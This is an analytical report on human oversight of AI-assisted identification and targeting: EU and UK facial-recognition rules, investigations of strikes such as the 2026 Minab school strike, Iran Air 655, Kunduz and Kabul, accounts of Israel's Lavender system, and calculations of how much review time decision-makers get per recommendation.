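The ban on live identification and its exceptions have applied since 2 February 2025. The EU postponed most of the other duties in July 2026 through an amending act. Articles 13, 14 and 26 will now apply to biometric identification systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The act's stated reason is that technical standards and national regulators were late.

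Police may have longer to comply, because public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems already on the market or in service by December 2027, unless a significant design change makes the deadline earlier. The 2030 deadline also covers new copies of an existing model, so a force could install software in 2028 that was first sold in 2027 and wait until 2030 to comply if the design had not changed. Until they must comply, searches of recordings fall under national law and the police data directive, which allows biometric processing only where strictly necessary.

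Article 5 already requires police to complete a fundamental rights assessment "as provided for in Article 27" before using live identification, but Article 27 has been postponed and will not apply until December 2027.

National laws differ widely. The German state of Hesse amended its police law in December 2024, and in July 2025 police in Frankfurt began using live face recognition around the main railway station, with a judge's approval, to look for people including missing persons and dangerous suspects. France's 2023 law for the Paris Olympics allowed software to detect events such as crowd surges in camera footage, but barred it from identifying people by their biometric features.

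In March 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition for petty offences, including attending a banned assembly. Campaigners, among them European Digital Rights, argued that this broke Article 5 of the AI Act. Their case depends on whether the searches are fast enough to count as real-time. If so, the searches are unlawful, because attending a banned assembly isn't on the Act's list of offences. Otherwise, they fall under the Act's rule on recordings, which does not apply yet. Once it does, its exception for initial identification might still remove the need for authorisation.

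### Military and national-security systems

None of these rules protects people a targeting system proposes to strike. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever operates them. A commander who approves a strike therefore has no right under the Act to accuracy figures or a second reviewer, even in the army of an EU state.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If police also use an intelligence agency's face recognition system to investigate burglaries, the Act covers that use. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the European Commission's guidance stresses reading such exclusions narrowly. Even on a narrow reading, the Act would not cover a system like Maven when armed forces use it only to find targets.

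### Live facial recognition in the United Kingdom

The AI Act does not bind police in Britain, who use live facial recognition far more freely than police in the EU. When the Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework in December 2025, no statute dealt specifically with the technology. Police relied on general common-law powers, on human rights, data protection and equality law, and on published policies.

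The main court ruling, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), came from a challenge by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face the police system had probably scanned. The Court of Appeal held the deployments unlawful because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had refused to disclose the details needed to test for this, citing commercial confidentiality. The court accepted that the refusal might be understandable but held that the police still had their own duty to check.

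Under guidance from the College of Policing, a senior officer, normally a superintendent or above, authorises each deployment, and no judge is involved. The permitted purposes are wider than in Article 5, because a watchlist can include people wanted for offences not on the EU's list. When the system produces an alert, an officer compares the live image with the watchlist photograph and decides whether to approach the person. British officers see more than Dillon's detective did, and can speak to the person before deciding whether to make an arrest.

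The British authorising officer can also consult published error rates. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory tested the software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. At a threshold of 0.6, the system falsely matched about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 when it held 1,000. If cameras scanned 100,000 people, the longer list would produce about 17 false alerts and the shorter one fewer than two. The officer could therefore cut false alerts by about 90% by shortening the watchlist from 10,000 people to 1,000 before the deployment.

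## Strikes approved on wrong or missing evidence

There is no published error rate for commanders' approvals of air strikes like the British one, and no judge reviews the evidence beforehand. Outsiders usually learn what the commander saw only if the strike goes badly wrong and the armed forces investigate. Investigators can interview staff and replay recordings, then compare what people in the system knew with what reached the commander. The most recent large case, a strike on an Iranian school, has no published inquiry yet, so its details are less certain than those of the older cases.

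### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

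The school building was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate school entrance. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Military Times reports that the school also had its own website.

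The US government has said little on the record, and its statements conflict. ProPublica reports that on 7 March President Trump said, without evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". On 19 May Admiral Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress that the military's inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). He said the inquiry was complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. In July, Trump accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

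Cooper's description may be partly right. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Iranian online maps mark living quarters for a Guard missile unit inside the compound, about 165 yards from the school. Those quarters could be a military target, but the school was on the other side of a wall. Cooper's remark also does not show whether anyone who approved the strike knew the building was a school.

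Almost everything else known about the approval comes from anonymous officials, mostly through Bloomberg and CNN. They describe an inquiry that the Pentagon hasn't published, and some of them may have reasons to blame another part of the military or the software. The officials agree that the information about the target was old, but differ on how much warning the commanders had.

### An old record and an unread note

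American targeting staff rely on MIDB, a database from the 1980s that people often have to update by hand. The Pentagon plans to replace it with a more automated system, MARS, but the replacement is years behind schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg report. Both systems are in use, and MIDB remains the authoritative source for target lists.

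MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, so one wrong record can cause errors in both the target list and the no-strike list. While MIDB listed the Minab building as a Guard facility, staff had a reason to consider it as a target and no reason to list it as protected. Comparing the two lists would not have exposed the mistake.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to MIDB, and the remarks never reached commanders. At least two of the tools analysts use to comment on imagery have historically lacked that connection. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years without correcting the database.

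The pictures that targeting staff used are harder to explain. The New York Times reported that they were seven years old, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reported that they did not show the school. But seven-year-old pictures in 2026 would date from about 2019, a year after the commercial image with the football pitch. Either the military's pictures were older or less sharp than the reports suggest, or they showed signs of a school and nobody recognised them.

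### The reviews before the strike

*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer, describes military procedures that provide several chances to catch an outdated record. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data on a target is old, intelligence officers are expected to update and verify it with newer imagery or data from a sister agency.

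A commander can also order target vetting, in which officials check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. They look at new imagery and at any disagreement about what the target is. Target validation is a separate check of whether a strike would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. A lawyer validating a strike can apply the law correctly and still approve an attack on a school if the record wrongly identifies it as a naval facility.

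US doctrine makes vetting optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for targets planned for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command did review targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it is unclear whether anyone started the formal vetting process. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told Bloomberg that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

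The Minab site then went through the usual chain of analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence in its military classification stayed high, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings. To a commander at the end of the chain, the earlier approvals would have looked like repeated confirmation. But if every reviewer relied on the same record, their agreement added little evidence, as when three police departments charged Kimberlee Williams based on one face search.

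*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises an account from CNN's sources. They say the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts that information on some Iranian targets needed re-verification, and that commanders who wanted to move quickly set the alerts aside. They also say analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first, which left fixed sites like the school largely unverified.

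An age alert is weaker evidence than the analyst's note because it doesn't identify what has changed. It would look the same for a naval headquarters and a school. But it can show staff which records to check first. Suppose 300 of 1,000 target records carry an alert, and 1% of those 300 are for sites that are now civilian buildings, compared with 0.1% of the other 700. On average, checking the 300 would find three of the 3.7 wrong records. If nearly every record carried an alert, staff would need another way to choose which to check first, such as how close a site is to homes. This may have been a problem with the opening targets, since CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind them was more than 10 years old.

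The commanders therefore had a veto over this target in name only, as long as they relied on the record alone. But if CNN's sources are right, they knew the record was unreliable and could have ordered a new image, which would have caused some delay but let them make an informed decision.

### What staff expected of the Maven Smart System

Staff entered the Minab site and other potential targets into the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut the time staff needed to work on target lists from hours to several minutes, according to people involved in the inquiry. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

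Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. It's not clear why they expected this. An analyst who believes the software checks the age of every record will take the absence of a warning as evidence that the record is current, even if the software makes no such check.

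A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said military users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. The company's denial and the officials' account can both be true, since software can do everything its contract requires and still do less than its users expect.

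CNN's account is in some tension with this one. If the target-development platform displayed age alerts, staff had less reason to assume that Maven would find the problem. The alerts may have appeared in a different tool or to different people, but published reports don't show whether they did.

Reports also conflict about how much the AI chose. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets". In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed people and the data they had failed to update. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly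 while the inquiry continued.

Whichever account is right, the wrong classification came from a human record that predated the software's use. Maven apparently carried the error forward into a list of recommended targets. Palantir has since built a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or disqualifying facts. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

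### The missing civilian-harm review

Specialists in civilian harm might also have questioned the classification. They map the civilians near a target, estimate who will be present and suggest safer ways to strike. The Pentagon expanded this work after a mistaken 2021 drone strike in Kabul. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it then cut the teams doing it by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team went from 10 people to one.

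Officials involved in the inquiry said that no member of that team reviewed the Minab site. A review wasn't mandatory but had become routine. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning, so a larger team might have had no more chance to object. They couldn't say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. A specialist who mapped civilians around the site might have found the school, but one who started from MIDB's list of protected sites might have missed it.

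### Waiting for the official findings

The investigating officer, a general from outside Central Command, submitted a report in April 2026. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts had finished two stages of the standard damage assessment within a week of the strike. Nobody ordered the third, in which analysts study all relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources called this omission unprecedented for such a strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay since April was due to the need to trace failures going back years.

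United Nations investigators found that American forces had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". They also found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a House bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to send it to the armed services committee. That deadline might not help, because the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on. The annual defence bill, which contains the provision, was still unfinished on 17 November (The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security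 Outlook* (2026)). On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) still described the causes of the school strike as undisclosed.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The Pentagon published its findings sooner in an earlier case. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the Pentagon released an edited version of his report the following month.

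The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles, had followed the airliner since soon after take-off. The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. He decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat from the air.

The ship's data tapes, which Fogarty's team recovered, recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along a civil air route and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members in the ship's command centre reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them and gaining speed. The fighter label probably began with an operator who picked up a military code while his equipment was still pointed at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had left, which military aircraft also used. Fogarty concluded that stress, and an unconscious tendency to make the data fit an expected attack, may have played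 a major part in the incident.

Rogers, who approved the strike, relied on what his crew called out. The large screens in front of him displayed the aircraft's position but not its altitude. Operators had to read the altitude from smaller displays and compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Someone called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

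The reported descent may also have come from a correct reading of the wrong aircraft's altitude. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match the number used by the Sides. In a plausible but unproven explanation, some later analysts have argued that the network reassigned 4474 to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so a crew member who looked up the old number would have seen a descent.

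Aegis did not recommend the attack, and Fogarty found that the system had worked as designed. He also found that no member of the crew had been negligent or culpable, given the short time available and the reports that Rogers received.

### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot batteries

Unlike Aegis on the Vincennes, the American Patriot air-defence system showed its crew what kind of threat its software had detected. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing the three people aboard.

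The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a second kind of identification signal.

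A British Board of Inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarised in 2004, found that the criteria for recognising a missile were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might use. The crew's training had taught them to recognise generic threats but had not prepared them for false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

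On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet flown by Lieutenant Nathan White after the software reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in an automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The officer had authority to refuse the launch, but hadn't realised that the order to prepare was in effect the approval.

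In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It criticised poor identification signals, weak information sharing between units, and a largely automatic operating method in which operators were trained to trust the software. That method suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

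Because real missiles were rare compared with aircraft sorties, a missile label was much less reliable than the crews had learned to expect. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a ballistic missile, it would have produced about four false missile labels alongside the nine real missiles, and roughly 30% of its missile labels would have been wrong.

### The hospital at Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Afghan forces, not software, had requested a strike on a different building, a former intelligence headquarters held by the Taliban. The American officer who authorised the strike was on the ground and could not see either building.

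General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, announced the main findings that November, and Central Command released a redacted report in April 2016. The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early in response to an emergency, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list that included the hospital. Its communications equipment then failed, so the crew could not send video or receive updates.

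The crew moved to a wider orbit over the city because they believed someone had fired a missile at them. From there, their targeting system pointed to an open field when given the Afghan coordinates. They looked for the nearest large building that fitted the verbal description and found the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

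One minute before firing, the gunship's crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram air base. Staff there had the no-strike list but didn't notice that the coordinates were on it. MSF telephoned about 12 minutes after the attack began. Commanders took another 17 minutes to recognise the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing. The inquiry found violations of the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but no intention to attack a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people.

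### The drone strike in Kabul

The team behind the Kabul strike had far more time to watch their target. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at the city's airport, an American drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

Intelligence had suggested that the militant group ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla in another attack. The strike team saw Ahmadi's white Corolla at a place they associated with the group and followed it for about eight hours. They interpreted his stops and the containers his colleagues loaded into the car as preparations for a bombing. The New York Times later reported that the containers held water. Corollas are among the most common cars in Kabul, so the car's match to the intelligence was weak evidence.

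The Pentagon first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake on 17 September. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and in November blamed errors in carrying out the operation, together with confirmation bias (reading new information as support for an existing belief) and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law.

Said also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the missile launch, though he cautioned that the child was easy to miss unless a viewer was looking. Nothing the Pentagon has published suggests that software recommended Ahmadi as a target.

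### Sorting the failures

The table sorts these errors by what went wrong with the evidence. The Minab row depends on anonymous accounts. "Misread" includes errors by both software and people.

| Case | Did software recommend or classify the target? | Data misread | Data stale | Contrary evidence never delivered | Contrary evidence delivered but discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab, 2026 | Yes, reportedly: Maven's list of recommended targets included the site | Possibly: later reviews left the classification unchanged | Yes: the database record and the imagery | Yes: the analyst's 2019 note | Yes, reportedly: alerts about old data |
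| Iran Air 655, 1988 | No: Aegis tracked the aircraft, and the crew identified it | Yes: the crew reported a climb as a descent | No | Partly: the captain's large screens omitted altitude | Yes: the call that it might be a commercial flight |
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes: as an anti-radiation missile | Yes: by the software | No | Yes: identification signals and the wider air picture | No |
| Hornet, 2003 | Yes: as a ballistic missile | Yes: by the software | No | Probably: tracking information from other units | Not established |
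| Kunduz, 2015 | No | Yes: the crew matched a description to the wrong building | No | Yes: the no-strike list never reached the aircraft | Yes: the targeting system's later, correct aim |
| Kabul, 2021 | No | Yes: the team took an aid worker's day for an attack plan and missed a child | No | Partly: not every team had the same information | Not established |

Minab is the only case in which stale data was the main problem, but it is also the only one in which staff chose the target from a database well in advance. In most of the others, people or software misread new information that arrived minutes or seconds before the attack. Six cases are too few to show how common each failure is, especially since the military investigates only the strikes it knows went wrong.

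### Whether better access would have prevented the errors

Minab is the clearest case where better access to evidence would have helped. A current image, a web search or the analyst's note could each have revealed the school. But staff who reviewed the building after 2019 did not change the record, so the note would have had to reach someone with a reason to act on it and the authority to remove the target.

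The need for speed is the strongest argument against further checks. Commanders wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and people and equipment can leave a building after the first strike. But the building itself can't move, so planners who doubted its record could have put it on a later day's list. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as acting quickly in combat, especially when the attacker chooses when to begin.

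The Tornado's crew would probably have survived if the battery had received a reliable identification signal or a shared picture of nearby aircraft. The battery's crew had a minute to decide, so they could only have used information already on their display. In the Hornet case, a clear separation between preparing to fire and firing would have helped more than additional information.

At Kunduz, a no-strike list on board would have given the crew a chance to discover their mistake. But headquarters had both the list and the coordinates and still missed the match. Software could have measured the distance from the proposed target to every protected site and raised an alarm within the one minute available. The same check would have failed at Minab, where the official records apparently did not list the school as protected.

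In the Vincennes case, the correct altitude was already on the crew's consoles, so more data would have helped little. A large altitude display with an arrow showing whether the plane was climbing or descending might have let Rogers catch the false report himself. The case of the Sides is some evidence that the available data was good enough for a correct judgement, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the Sides was not in the gunfight and its captain did not believe he was under attack.

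More access to the evidence would probably have helped least in Kabul, where the strike team had eight hours of video and misunderstood most of it. Said recommended a separate "red team" to challenge the strike team's conclusions. An earlier verdict can sway a second reviewer, as it did in the face recognition experiment, so the red team should watch the video before anyone tells them that the driver is a suspected bomber.

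## Time and volume in the review of recommendations

A red team needs most of a working day to watch eight hours of drone video, and a commander with hundreds of proposed targets cannot wait that long for each one. An approver who may open every file but has time to read only the label still has a nominal veto. The average time available is easy to work out:

Minutes per check = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ (recommendations × checks per recommendation)

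Suppose 20 reviewers each work 12 hours on 1,000 recommendations. Each recommendation needs four checks: what the target is, how old the information is, whether there is contrary evidence, and who lives nearby. The reviewers have 14,400 minutes for 4,000 checks, or 3.6 minutes for each. The real figure would be lower, because people eat, hand over shifts and wait for images to load. Army leaders hoped Maven would allow a pace of 72 seconds per decision, which would leave 18 seconds for each check.

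A reviewer might be able to compare two satellite images in 3.6 minutes, but would have less than half a second per face to look through all 486 candidates from the Williams search.

If an organisation drops three of the four checks but keeps the total review time the same, the time per check rises from 3.6 minutes to 14.4, even though the review has become worse. The time per check therefore means little unless the organisation also states what reviewers checked.

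Software that proposes targets increases the number of recommendations without adding reviewers. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's military, said the military had gone from 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day in May 2021 with the help of a machine. These figures count targets proposed, not targets struck. The later rate is 730 times the earlier one, so with the same staff, a target that once got a 40-hour week of attention would get a little over three minutes. The New Indian Express reported that the American staff who prepared the opening strikes on Iran, including the one on the Minab school, had a matter of days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets.

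### What intelligence officers said about Lavender

The most detailed public account of fast review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, reports the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) distinguishes Lavender from the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which lists buildings to attack.

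According to these officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be an active militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned the characteristics of known militants and looked for those characteristics in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

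Anyone whose rating passed a threshold became a potential target. The system marked about 37,000 people at its peak, most of them supposedly junior militants. In earlier wars, officers had cross-checked the evidence on each proposed human target, but the lists then contained only a few dozen senior figures.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They found it was right about 90% of the time, and the army approved its sweeping use. After that, the sources said, officers did not have to find out why the software had marked someone or examine the raw intelligence. One senior officer, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target to confirm that the person was male, which he could do by listening to a voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list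 was probably a mistake.

The check could not catch a man whom Lavender had marked by mistake. B. said a common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Listening to the voice would reveal that his wife now had the phone, but not that his brother did. If 10 of 100 people were marked by mistake and two of those 10 were women, the check would remove the two women and leave eight errors among the remaining 98 people.

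Lack of time doesn't fully explain why B. spent only 20 seconds on each check. He said he did dozens a day, and even 100 would have taken only about 33 minutes. He probably had other work, but the procedure he described didn't require more than that. A longer check would have achieved little without the raw intelligence.

The 20 seconds were only part of the process. B. said permission to bomb also depended on an examination of the expected civilian deaths. But two of the sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 such deaths for every junior militant. This fixed allowance saved time because nobody had to weigh each case separately. Another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home. One source said that on a day when the number of attacks had fallen, he added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative.

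### What the 10% error rate measured

The reported check counted errors in a sample of people Lavender had marked, so it estimated the share of labels that were right. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of error would be only about three percentage points either way.

A larger uncertainty is what the checkers counted as correct, because they tested whether someone was affiliated with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed civilians. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers counted police officers as correct results, fewer than 90% of the people Lavender marked were fighters.

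B. also said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. Suppose a list of 27,000 people has an error rate of 10%, and a lower threshold adds 10,000 people, 30% of them wrongly listed. The error rate for the whole list rises to about 15%, and the original sample would not reveal the change. If the 10% rate did apply to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly listed.

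The training method may have made errors harder to measure. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes it as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers using this method have a set of confirmed militants and a large group of people whose status they don't know, but no group of confirmed civilians on which to count false alarms.

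### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) rejects this account. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence, and says that a person's inclusion cannot be the sole basis for identifying him as a target. Under its procedures, an analyst must examine the intelligence, an authorised officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In a reply to *The Guardian*, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" and said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one.

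The military issued further denials in October 2026, after the release of *NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham, who reported the Lavender story, and Rachel Szor. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports the military's statement that its directives had never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. The military also said that the intelligence staff in the film generally knew only the early stages of the process. JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* reports the military's claim that its later procedures have led to demands for additional intelligence.

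Much of this denial concerns what the directives require. Officers can be required to examine every target and still spend 20 seconds on each, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The point about later stages is fair, because an intelligence officer may not know what a lawyer or commander did with a target. But a lawyer who receives the name of a man already classified as a militant can assess the danger to his neighbours and still need the underlying intelligence to tell whether he is a militant.

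The two sides disagree more directly about prediction. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, after which his team set a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture makes it hard to believe that the military had no such tool, though it does not show how officers used one after October 2023.

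### What later reporting adds

*The New York Times* interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for an investigation published in December 2024. More than 25 of them had helped to select or vet targets, according to *Country News*. The *Times* concluded that Israel had struck Gaza at a pace that made it hard to confirm that targets were legitimate, according to *The Jerusalem Post*. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said its methods remained lawful.

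A *Washington Post* investigation, carried by the NZ Herald, found that Habsora quickly generated hundreds of additional targets so that the campaign could continue without interruption. The military told the newspaper, in a reply carried by Ynet, that its AI tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate. Both investigations support the officers' description of constant pressure for more targets, but neither confirms the figures of 20 seconds or 10%.

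*NAZA* contains interviews with 24 anonymous people. One of them said that Lavender had a 15% margin of error and had linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticises the film for offering no independent verification. The number of phones does not contradict the earlier figure of 37,000 people, since one person can have several. But the film only weakly corroborates the 2024 article, because Abraham was behind both.

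It is also unclear how long the minimal checks lasted. One of the 2024 sources said that mass strikes on junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said that for many months the male-or-female check was the only supervision of the identification. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. The reported error rate comes from the officers' description of an internal check that no outsider has audited.

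### Experiments on time pressure and overload

Time pressure can make people follow a machine more closely without feeling less confident. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with advice from an AI system. They made 280 estimates under time pressure and 280 without it. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with the AI) to 1 (complete agreement), average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5.

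The difference is small, and greater reliance does harm only when the advice is wrong. But if the same holds for targeting staff, a commander who asks reviewers how confident they are won't find out whether they are too rushed.

Average reliance can also hide large differences between people. In pilot studies for *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), many participants reported either ignoring the AI's assistance or relying on it heavily. Of two reviewers who each refuse 5% of recommendations, one may be checking carefully while the other refuses a few at random. The paper also compares showing the AI's advice at the start with showing it after the person has made an initial judgement. Showing it later reduced overreliance in earlier research, but it slows people down, so a busy unit is likely to drop this safeguard first.

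More material can make decisions worse, as longer candidate lists did for Heyer and colleagues' face examiners and random biographies did for Stewart and Kukucka's participants. A unit that responds to a bad strike by adding 10 documents to each file, without adding reviewers, could therefore make worse decisions. It would do better to add the one document that could change the decision, such as a dated image.

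### Minimum times, caps and lapsing cases

A minimum review time would rule out 20-second approvals. It would also limit volume, because the formula works in reverse:

Most recommendations = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ (checks per recommendation × minimum minutes per check)

If each check in the earlier example must take at least 15 minutes, the 20 reviewers can handle 240 recommendations in 12 hours instead of 1,000. A commander who sets this minimum but still expects 1,000 decisions has set a rule that staff can't follow and will probably break. A minimum also doesn't ensure that reviewers read the evidence, since a reviewer can stare at the screen for 15 minutes and then approve the target.

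A cap on recommendations per reviewer, 12 per shift in this example, has the same effect more openly. Its main advantage is that it counters demands for more targets, like those B. described, because staff who want to send a reviewer a 13th case must decide which of the other 12 matters less. Its weakness is that cases differ in difficulty, so a cap based on simple ones would be too high for cases like that of a man whose phone has changed hands three times.

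Limited review time is better spent on the most doubtful cases, as long as the software's confidence is well calibrated. The reported Lavender procedure sorted cases by the target's importance instead. One source defended spending officers' time only on senior commanders, saying a junior militant wasn't worth it. But the army had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, so their identities were the least certain. The neighbours of a wrongly marked man are also no safer if the army thinks he is junior.

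A sensible order of review would combine the chance of error with the number of people at risk. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases that look certain. In the earlier example of a program confused by snow, a random sample of 10 cases scored at 95% would have contained about five errors on average, enough to warn staff that the scores were no longer reliable.

Some cases will remain unreviewed at the end of the shift. If the rule is that these cases lapse, nobody may act on them until someone nominates them again with current information. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers reach a random 240. If the other 760 go ahead, about 76 wrong strikes follow. If they lapse, those strikes don't happen, but about 684 correct recommendations have to wait. Courts already apply a similar rule, since a warrant that no judge has signed doesn't authorise an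 arrest. Without a minimum review time per case, a lapse rule may encourage reviewers to rush through the last 50 cases before the deadline.

### When delay costs lives

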